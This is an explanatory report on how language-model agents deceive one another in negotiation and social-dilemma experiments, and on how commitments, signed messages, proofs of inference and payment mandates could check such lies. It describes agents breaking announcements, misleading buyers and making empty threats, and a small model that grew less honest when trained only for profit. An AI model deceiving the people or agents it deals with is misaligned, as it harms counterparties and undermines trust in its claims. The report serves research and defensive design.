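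In the weakest-link game, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort anyone makes, so players do best by matching one another and have good reason to announce truthfully. In the diner's dilemma, their interests conflict. Five diners split a bill equally, and each orders either a cheap dish, which costs $2 and is worth $5 to the diner, or an expensive one, which costs $8 and is worth $10. Each gains $3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and $2 if everyone orders the expensive one. But a diner who switches to the expensive dish gets $5 more in value and pays only $1.20 more, so each diner is better off ordering it whatever the others do.

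GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned $2.00 each. Llama agents broke their announcements just as often, but they announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and earned $2.99. Counting broken promises would make the two groups look equally deceptive, although the Llama agents' false announcements cost their partners nothing. The GPT-5.2 agents can't have fooled one another for long, since their trust scores stayed close to the minimum of 1 out of 5.

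Most breaches were planned. In the groups with the most breaches, more than 90% came from agents that had privately planned to announce one thing and do another. But in the volunteer's dilemma, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's breaches were planned, and it mostly changed its plan after hearing the others. The set-up may have encouraged planned breaches, because the planning prompt asked separately about the action and the announcement, which suggested that they could differ, and the software reminded each agent of its plan before it acted.

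Some agents became more honest with experience. In the diner's dilemma, Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round and 6% in the second, after which the rate settled between 12% and 28%. More honesty didn't always mean more cooperation. When a Claude agent joined four GPT-5.2 agents, both models began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round, they were truthfully announcing the expensive dish. Average trust rose from about 1.3 to 4.0, but every agent still earned $2.00.

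Models also responded differently to announcements. Llama often ordered the cheap dish when the others announced it, as though the announcements were binding. GPT-5.2 and Claude ordered the expensive dish anyway. Whenever this happened to a lone Llama agent, it lost $1.80 and each of the others gained $3.20.

| Group of five in the diner's dilemma | Llama agent's average | Average of the other four |
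|---|---|---|
| One Llama, announcing first, and four GPT-5.2 | $0.82 | $2.37 |
| One Llama, announcing first, and four Claude | $0.02 | $2.62 |

The gap lasted for all ten rounds. It grew when Llama announced after hearing everyone else, because it then had more false announcements to rely on. The gaps were small in games where following an announcement doesn't give money to those who ignore it. So two firms whose agents run on different models can't assume that "we will pay $1.80" means the same thing to both agents. The firms need to agree beforehand which messages count as firm offers and what will enforce them.

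### Misleading a buyer without profiting from it

In the rice negotiations run by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the less-informed side took most of the gains with all five off-the-shelf models, whereas standard bargaining theory predicts that the better-informed side will. Buyers that did not know the seller's limit took between 58% and 70% of the available gains, and sellers that did not know the buyer's limit took between 62% and 68%. Informed agents usually misled the other side, and the game's code carried out every agreed trade without checking any of the claims.

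The opening offers explain much of this. An uninformed agent knew only a range that contained the other side's limit, and it usually opened near the end of that range that favoured it. In 66–71% of negotiations its first offer was beyond the other side's true limit, compared with 5–7% when both sides knew both prices. Informed agents made less demanding first offers and conceded more, perhaps because they knew a deal was possible. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare the uninformed agent's ignorance to one of Schelling's commitments, since an agent that doesn't know it is asking too much can hold out more firmly.

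The informed seller's messages do not seem to have helped it. When the experimenters had GPT-5.2 agents exchange only prices, without messages, the uninformed buyer's advantage fell by about half, while the uninformed seller's advantage hardly changed. Each model bargained only against itself, so these results may not apply to negotiations between different models.

Training a model only for profit can make it less honest. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with its bargaining profit as the only reward. The trained buyer moved the price in its favour by 45% of the available gains, and its honesty score fell by 0.35 on the scale from 0 to 4. The trained seller moved the price in its favour by up to 47%, and its honesty score fell by up to 0.72 points. In one version, the average price was higher than the goods were worth to the untrained buyer, so it lost money by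 trading.

The trained buyer relied on its messages, and almost all of its gain disappeared without them. The trained seller relied more on aggressive offers. It kept its better price without messages, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 63% to 2.5%. When both sides had the training, they made fewer deals than before, and in some conditions their total gains fell by up to 14% of what was available.

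Nobody had rewarded the model for lying. A firm that trains its negotiating agent to maximize profit could unintentionally get the same result, so it is not very reassuring that off-the-shelf models failed to profit from misleading others. But the training results come from one small model with its reasoning turned off, and larger models may respond differently.

### False threats and shared information

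*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* put twenty GPT-5 mini agents in a game where they built industry and weapons, attacked their neighbours and used up a shared natural resource. They could announce whom they would attack next, but the announcements were not binding. When the instructions permitted lying, the share of false announcements rose from 44% to 65%.

Agents rarely promised peace and then attacked (between 0.4% and 2% of announcements). Far more often, they threatened an attack that never came or named one target and attacked another. Allowing agents to lie doubled the share of announcements that named the wrong target, from 17% to 34%. When agents could see how truthful each neighbour had been, the overall rate of false announcements barely changed, though broken promises of peace became even rarer.

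Some of these false announcements may have been honest when the agents made them. Agents announced attacks one turn ahead, and by the next turn the target might have rearmed or another neighbour might have become a better target. The announcements were useful despite being unreliable. The resource ran out in 40% of games without announcements and in 7% of games with them, although attacks rose slightly.

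In a further test, the experimenters told agents how much of the shared resource remained. Between 65% and 70% of announcements were false with or without this information, but agents that had it made more empty threats and named the wrong target less often. Agents in this test were allowed to lie, and each condition had only five games. The test doesn't show what would happen if agents had to disclose their own plans or holdings.

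### Contracts with automatic payments

*Get It Cooperating* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of enforced agreements between language-model agents. Agents running on GPT-4, now an old model, could propose a contract under which anyone who acted selfishly would pay the others. If the others accepted, the game's code made the payments at the end of the round, so an agent could still break the agreement but couldn't avoid the payment.

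In the prisoner's dilemma, one agent calculated that cheating would bring in $30, but a $15 penalty would leave it with $15, less than the $20 from keeping the agreement. With contracts, total rewards tripled in the prisoner's dilemma and rose by 40% in a public-goods game. They rose by a third in a more complicated game, where agents harvest apples that grow back faster when more are left nearby.

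The contracts didn't always work. In one public-goods game, an agent refused every contract and contributed nothing, and the others began to copy it. Agents also did worse when they could decide more of the terms, such as whom a contract covered and how long it lasted. When only half of the agents in the apple game could make contracts, they earned 28.6% more than the rest, who responded by picking apples more aggressively. Each game had only five or ten runs, so the exact gains are uncertain. The study measured rewards and cooperation, but not whether agents lied.

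### Contracts, mediators and reputation compared

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of encouraging cooperation, testing six models in four games where a player does better by acting selfishly in a single encounter. Without any such encouragement, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, nearly always acted selfishly.

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose the players accept a contract under which a lone defector transfers 2 to the other player. Each player then gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so even a selfish player cooperates.

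A mediator works without payments. Each player can choose its own action or let the mediator choose, and everyone knows the mediator's rule in advance. If both players let the mediator choose, it cooperates for both. If only one does, it defects for that player. Nobody can exploit a player that uses the mediator, much as with Tennenholtz's program that delivers only to its own copy.

The agents designed the contracts and mediators themselves. Each agent proposed one, and all voted on which to use. The game then enforced the contract's payments or carried out the mediator's choices. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn the most.

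| What the game added | Average with all six models | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| New partners each round, with a record of their own and their past partners' behaviour | 0.23 | Not tested |
| New partners each round, with a record of their own behaviour | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| A mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| A contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

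These differences would not be expected from theory alone. Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium with repetition, a mediator, a contract or the more detailed kind of reputation record, but everyone defecting is also an equilibrium. Contracts may have done best because they left agents with the simplest decision once everyone had accepted the contract.

Reputation performed poorly, and giving agents more history made the results worse. Agents were less likely to cooperate with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. A log of past behaviour may therefore do little to build trust between agents that can't use it effectively.

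The gains from contracts were also uneven. The version of Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, because it also collected payments from others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. Agents sometimes wrote faulty contracts. In the public-goods game, 94% of proposals made cooperation at least as good as defecting whatever the others did. In a game where one player invests and the other decides whether to share the return, most models did this in only 50–67% of their proposals.

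All the agents in these games knew all the payoffs and made no promises they could break. The results therefore don't show whether an agent with an enforced contract would still lie about its costs before signing. Tewolde and colleagues leave games where agents read each other's programs to future research.

### Students with different degrees of commitment

Fréchette and colleagues tested commitment and evidence separately in an experiment with 384 students at New York University. The computer drew one ball at random from an urn holding one red ball and two blue ones. A receiver earned $2 for guessing the ball's colour correctly. A sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red, like the prosecutor who always wants a conviction.

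As in the model described earlier, the sender announced a disclosure policy but might be free to revise it after learning the colour. The software held senders to their policies with a probability of 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the group. For half of the groups, it also prevented senders from naming the wrong colour, so they could only name the true one or send a message that named no colour.

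Fréchette and colleagues measured how much the messages revealed by calculating how closely a perfectly rational receiver's guesses would follow the colour of the ball. A score of 0 means the messages revealed nothing useful, and 1 means they revealed everything. For example, saying "red" for every red ball and half of the blue ones scores 0.50. These results are from the 2019 version of the study.

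| | 20% commitment | 80% commitment | Full commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| False messages possible: predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| False messages possible: observed | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| False messages blocked: predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| False messages blocked: observed | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

As the theory predicts, stronger commitment made messages more informative when senders could lie and less informative when they couldn't. Students also abandoned their policies when they had the chance. With 80% commitment and false messages possible, their original policies scored 0.43 and their revised ones only 0.02. When the software blocked false messages, the score rose from 0.83 for the original policies to 0.99 for the revised ones, because senders who had planned to hide red balls now wanted to reveal them.

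Receivers understood much of this. When false messages were possible and commitment was weak, they mostly ignored the announced policy. With full commitment, they were more likely to guess red when the policy made a "red" message stronger evidence of red.

The largest departure from theory came with full commitment, where blocking false messages should have made no difference. The score was 0.77 with false messages blocked and 0.34 without. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the gap to senders who behaved as though they had no commitment. These senders revealed every red ball when they couldn't lie, instead of promising to hide them, and said "red" so often when they could lie that the message meant little.

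Among these students, a rule against false statements protected receivers better than the theory predicts. It might protect them less against a software agent trained to exploit commitment fully. Fréchette and colleagues also review earlier experiments in which receivers were not suspicious enough when a sender showed no evidence, and senders revealed less than unraveling would predict.

### Trials that are still missing

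None of these experiments gave agents a real hash commitment or a zero-knowledge proof. The table shows what each one enforced and measured.

| Experiment | What the rules enforced | Who enforced it | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot games (Shi and colleagues) | Nothing | Nobody | Breaches of assigned announcements |
| Repeated games (Shi and colleagues) | Nothing | Nobody, though partners could stop trusting a cheat | Breaches of agents' own announcements, and payoffs |
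| Bargaining (Miceli-Barone and colleagues) | The agreed trade, but no claim | The game's code | Honesty, as scored by other models, and profit |
| Shared-resource game (*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*) | Nothing | Nobody | False announcements of attacks, and survival |
| Early contracts (Yan and colleagues) | Agreed payments | The game's code | Rewards and cooperation |
| Contracts and mediators (Tewolde and colleagues) | Agreed payments, or the mediator's choices | The game's code | Payoffs and cooperation |
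| Students (Fréchette and colleagues) | The announced policy, with a set probability, and in half of the groups the truth of messages | The laboratory's software | How much the messages revealed |

None of the studies with language models both counted lies and used enforced promises, contracts or mediators. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* comes closer, because it counts broken promises and adds enforcement at a later stage. The nearest work on cryptographic tools does not fill this gap either. Kocakir and Ugurdag designed a hash protocol for hidden numbers but have not reported games that use it. Bottazzi and Park presented agents with simulated attestations, but measured how much the agents disclosed, not whether they told the truth.

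A trial could start from the repeated games. Each agent would seal its real action before making its announcement, and the game would carry out the sealed action. In one version, nobody would see the action until the end of the round. In another, the agent could also attach a zero-knowledge proof that the sealed action matched its announcement. Soundness already rules out a valid proof of a false announcement, so the experiment would show how often agents decline to give a proof, whether their partners treat a missing proof as a warning, and whether agents start misleading each other about something the proof doesn't cover.

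Testing claims about facts would need a different game. The rice negotiation would work well because the experimenters know both reservation prices and can identify every false claim. They could compare agents that seal a price they choose with agents that receive a price signed by the game. If sealing alone made agents more honest, the reason would have to be psychological or learned from training data.

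## Which lies remain in a negotiation between two agents

Until someone runs such trials, working through a hypothetical purchase can show which lies the tools leave possible. A shop's agent is selling a coffee grinder to a shopper's agent. The grinder cost the shop $60 and the shopper would pay up to $100, so together they would gain $40 from a sale.

The agents agree on a rule. The shop's agent names its cost, the shopper's agent names its limit, and they trade at the price halfway between them unless the cost is above the limit. If both are honest, the price is $80 and each side gains $20. Suppose for now that only the shop's agent might lie.

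### Lies about the price

Without a commitment, the shop's agent could wait until it hears "$100" and then name a cost of $98, which gives a price of $99. If the agents first exchange salted hashes of their numbers, the shop can't change its number afterwards. This takes one extra exchange of messages. The shop could still refuse to open its hash, so someone has to hold a deposit that the shop would forfeit if it refused.

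The seal doesn't stop the shop from misstating its cost at the start. If it seals $85, the price is $92.50, and the lie moves $12.50 from the shopper to the shop. Sealing makes the lie riskier, because a shopper with a limit of $80 would now walk away. But if the shop thinks the limit is equally likely to be anything from $60 to $140, always claiming $85 still raises its average profit from $20.00 to $26.64, even though it loses 31% of its sales.

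The shopper's agent can stop this lie by insisting on an invoice signed by the wholesaler, whom the shopper then has to trust. The halfway rule reveals the shop's cost anyway, but in ordinary haggling the shop could keep the signed figure secret with a range proof, which takes only milliseconds.

The shop also says its delivery charge depends only on weight and distance, but its software adds $5 for shoppers with high limits. To prevent this, the shop can commit to its delivery tariff before it learns the limit, then prove that the tariff ignores the limit and produces the charge. The shopper doesn't have to trust anyone to calculate the charge honestly. Publishing a tariff this simple would be easier, so the proof is useful mainly if the shop wants to hide the tariff from competitors.

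### Lies about the agent and its promises

The shop says its agent runs on an open model that an auditor found honest, but it uses a version trained for profit. A proof of inference would reveal the switch. With Sable, a proof covering 4,096 tokens would take about 90 seconds and cost 0.16% of the $40 to be gained. The lie fails if the shopper's agent waits for the proof before paying, but a proof collected after payment can only expose it. Attested hardware avoids the wait, but the shopper then has to trust the chip's maker as well as the auditor.

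During the chat, the shop's agent offers free returns for 30 days. When the shopper sends the grinder back, the shop denies making the offer. If the agents signed their messages, the shopper can prove that the denial is false. Signing takes less than a millisecond per message. The shopper still has to trust whoever confirmed that the signing key belongs to the shop, and may need a court or card company to enforce the offer.

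The agent also promises delivery by Friday, although the shop has no grinders and no plan to order any. A proof can't establish what the shop intends, but escrow makes the lie unprofitable because the shop gets the $80 only when a courier confirms delivery. The shop waits days for its money, and both sides have to trust the escrow service and the courier. The courier can confirm that a box arrived, but probably not that it contained a working grinder.

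### Lies that pass the checks

The shop shows the shopper's agent an invoice for an earlier batch of the same grinder, bought at $75 each. The invoice is real and its signature is valid, but the price still rises to $87.50. The shopper's agent can prevent this by asking for the invoice that lists this grinder's serial number. The shop might then leave out a year-end rebate. The shopper's agent has to know what to ask for, and someone outside the shop has to be willing to sign a complete record.

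The shop can also falsify the record if the wholesaler helps. The wholesaler signs an invoice for $85 and secretly pays the shop back $25. Every check succeeds, and the price is again $92.50. Fetching the invoice directly from the wholesaler's website would not help, because this confirms only the source of the data, as Allen and colleagues point out.

A second record, such as the wholesaler's bank statements, could expose the false invoice, but a shopper will rarely see one. The invoice covers the whole batch, so if 1,000 similar shoppers buy from that batch, the shop gains $12,500, minus whatever the wholesaler charges for its help.

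| Lie | Tool | Stopped or exposed? | Time | Whom the shopper has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a sealed number | Salted hash | Stopped | One extra exchange of messages | Nobody, except whoever holds the deposit |
| Misstating the cost | Signed invoice, with a range proof if the cost is secret | Stopped, if the shopper checks before paying | Milliseconds | The wholesaler |
| Misdescribing the delivery tariff | Commitment to the tariff and a proof of each charge | Stopped, if the shopper checks before paying | Short for a simple tariff | Nobody, for the calculation |
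| Running a different model | Proof of inference or attested hardware | Stopped if the shopper waits for the evidence, otherwise exposed | About 90 seconds for a proof; less with attested hardware | The auditor, and the chip's maker if the shop uses attested hardware |
| Denying an earlier message | Signed messages | Exposed | Under a millisecond per message | Whoever vouches for the shop's key |
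| Promising a delivery that it does not intend | Escrow | Neither, but the lie no longer pays | Payment waits for delivery | The escrow service and the courier |
| Telling a selective truth | A question agreed in advance | Stopped only for omissions that the question covers | The time needed to agree on the question | Whoever signs the complete record |
| Falsifying the record | A second, independent record | Exposed at best | The length of an audit | The wholesaler, or whoever keeps the second record |

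A shopper's agent that used every tool in the table could still pay $92.50 if the wholesaler helped the shop.

### What agent protocols can carry

Agents from different companies need an agreed place in their messages for commitments and proofs. Gopalakrishna found no such place in two leading protocols, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to one another. Developers could add one to either protocol.

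Developers download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The list of changes for MCP's July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026) includes nothing for proofs or attestations, but it does include a standard way for each side to declare which optional extensions it supports.

The Model Context Protocol blog describes a process for making experimental extensions official. This version of the protocol has two official extensions, one for interactive screens and one for long-running tasks. The tasks extension might suit a 90-second proof of inference, because a server can reply immediately with a reference number and the other side can ask for the result later.

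The new version also removes sessions, so any of a company's servers can handle any request. A shop's server that receives a sealed number would have to give the shopper's agent a reference to it, and the agent would include that reference in later requests.

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that A2A treats the other agent as opaque. The shopper's agent can't see the shop's model, tools or plans, so the basic protocol doesn't help it detect that the shop has switched models. However, messages can contain structured data, which could include a proof. The A2A project's documentation describes extensions that require messages to follow a particular format.

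A2A also lets a company sign its agent card, a file that describes the agent and gives its address. Without a signature, an impostor can copy a trusted shop's card and change only the address. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card, but Ghumare points out that the shopper's agent still has to decide whether to trust the company that signed it. The signature doesn't cover later messages, so it wouldn't settle the dispute about returns.

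Gopalakrishna built a format called zk-attach that carries the gateway's proofs over both protocols, and the gateway's checks worked in live tests on each. The format is still a proposal. It could help with the grinder's cost, but not with the promise to deliver. Gopalakrishna allows 10 to 50 milliseconds for an agent's call to a tool and up to a second for a handoff between agents. Range proofs easily meet these limits, but a 90-second proof of inference does not. Adding real hardware attestation would lengthen the message to several kilobytes and require the operator to register a new measurement whenever it rebuilt the proving program.

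A simpler option is for a shop to publish its agent's rules. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a machine-readable format for this, and software can check that a card is complete and consistent. But the paper leaves cryptographic attestation to future versions, so a shopper would have to trust that the agent follows the card.

### What a shopping agent offers the seller

A shopping agent can give a seller signed evidence that it has permission to buy. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), originally from Google, defines a format for this evidence. PPC Land reports that Google released version 0.2 on 28 April 2026. Google has contributed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops sign-in standards.

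AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who tells an agent to buy some shoes when the price drops below $100. The grinder purchase would work like this:

1. The shopper approves the conditions, including a maximum of $100, on a screen that no language model controls. This creates signed permissions called mandates.
2. The shop signs a checkout that lists the grinder and the $80 price.
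3. The shopper's agent signs mandates for this purchase, which include a hash of the checkout.
4. The shop checks the hash and the conditions on what the agent may buy. Payment companies check the amount against the maximum.
5. The shop and its payment processor return signed receipts.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats AI agents as potential attackers, so ordinary code has to run all these checks. The records would help settle a dispute over what the shopper ordered or what price the shop accepted. They would also cover the returns offer if the agents had included it in the checkout. The shop's signature on the checkout signals that it will fulfil the order, but the protocol doesn't hold the payment until the shop has done so.

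The mandates don't show what the grinder cost, how the shop sets its prices or which model its agent uses. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes the mandates as a durable record of consent. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) announced Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which provides evidence of what the user approved. Verifiable Intent's conditions cover what an agent may buy and how it may pay, according to a draft submitted to the IETF.

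The shopper's agent might lie too. If it named a limit of $70 instead of $100, the price would fall to $65. An invoice can't show what a grinder is worth to someone. A mandate with a $70 maximum would stop the agent from paying more, but it wouldn't prove the shopper's limit, because the shopper could sign another for $100 a minute later. The board of Schelling's purchasing agent, by contrast, could not meet again for months.

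An honest maximum can also leak. In an example from AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the user authorises up to $200 and the agent spends $199. The payment companies can see both numbers in the mandates. AP2 doesn't send the payment mandate to a shop in its role as seller, but it allows one company to have several roles. A shop that processes its own payments could therefore see a user's $100 maximum, reject an $80 purchase and ask for $99.

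A range proof could show that $80 is within the maximum without revealing the maximum. AP2 doesn't include one, but developers can add new kinds of conditions by specifying their format and how to check them. There is legal precedent for using such proofs. Gopalakrishna notes that the EU's rules on digital identity wallets name zero-knowledge proofs as a way to confirm a statement about a person without revealing the underlying data.

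Lumar's *AP2* described AP2's adoption as "early pilots" in July 2026, and nobody had independently measured its use.

### When one lie replaces another

The value of a check depends on the most profitable lie still available to the shop, as well as the lie the check stops. If nobody checks the shop's claim about the grinder's cost, the shop can gain an extra $12.50 by lying. If the shopper's agent asks for a signed invoice, the shop can show the old $75 one and still gain $7.50, so the request saves the shopper only $5. Asking for the invoice with the right serial number saves the other $7.50, unless the wholesaler helps the shop cheat.

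A shop that has to prove its cost could lie about the product instead, for example by selling a returned grinder as new. If the shopper pays $80 but would have paid only $50 for a returned grinder, the shopper loses $30, even though the proof of cost is valid.

The experiments by Taraz and colleagues and by Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that agents can use tactics other than false statements, such as selective truths and aggressive offers, but neither measured whether agents switch tactics when one lie is ruled out. Researchers could test this directly by letting agents lie about both cost and quality, then requiring proof of cost and checking whether lies about quality increase.

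The shop can also decline to prove anything. The shopper learns more from this when more shops can provide a proof. Suppose half of all shops paid $60 for the grinder and half paid $85, and those that paid $85 prove it whenever they can. If every shop can provide a proof, any shop that doesn't must have paid $60. If 95% can, only about 5% of the shops that provide no proof paid $85. If only 20% can, 44% of the shops that provide no proof paid $85, so a missing proof is weak evidence that a shop paid $60.

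The time a proof takes also matters. A shop that already has a signed invoice has little excuse for refusing a proof that takes a few milliseconds, but one that refuses a proof of inference may just not want to keep its customers waiting for 90 seconds.

Refusal is also hard to interpret when proofs are an optional extension. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that MCP clients and servers declare which extensions they support. A shop that wants to hide its cost could leave the proof extension off its list and look the same as a shop that never installed it. Gopalakrishna's gateway avoids this problem by rejecting every order that lacks a required proof. An online marketplace could set the same rule for sellers, but the rule would exclude honest shops whose wholesalers don't sign their invoices.
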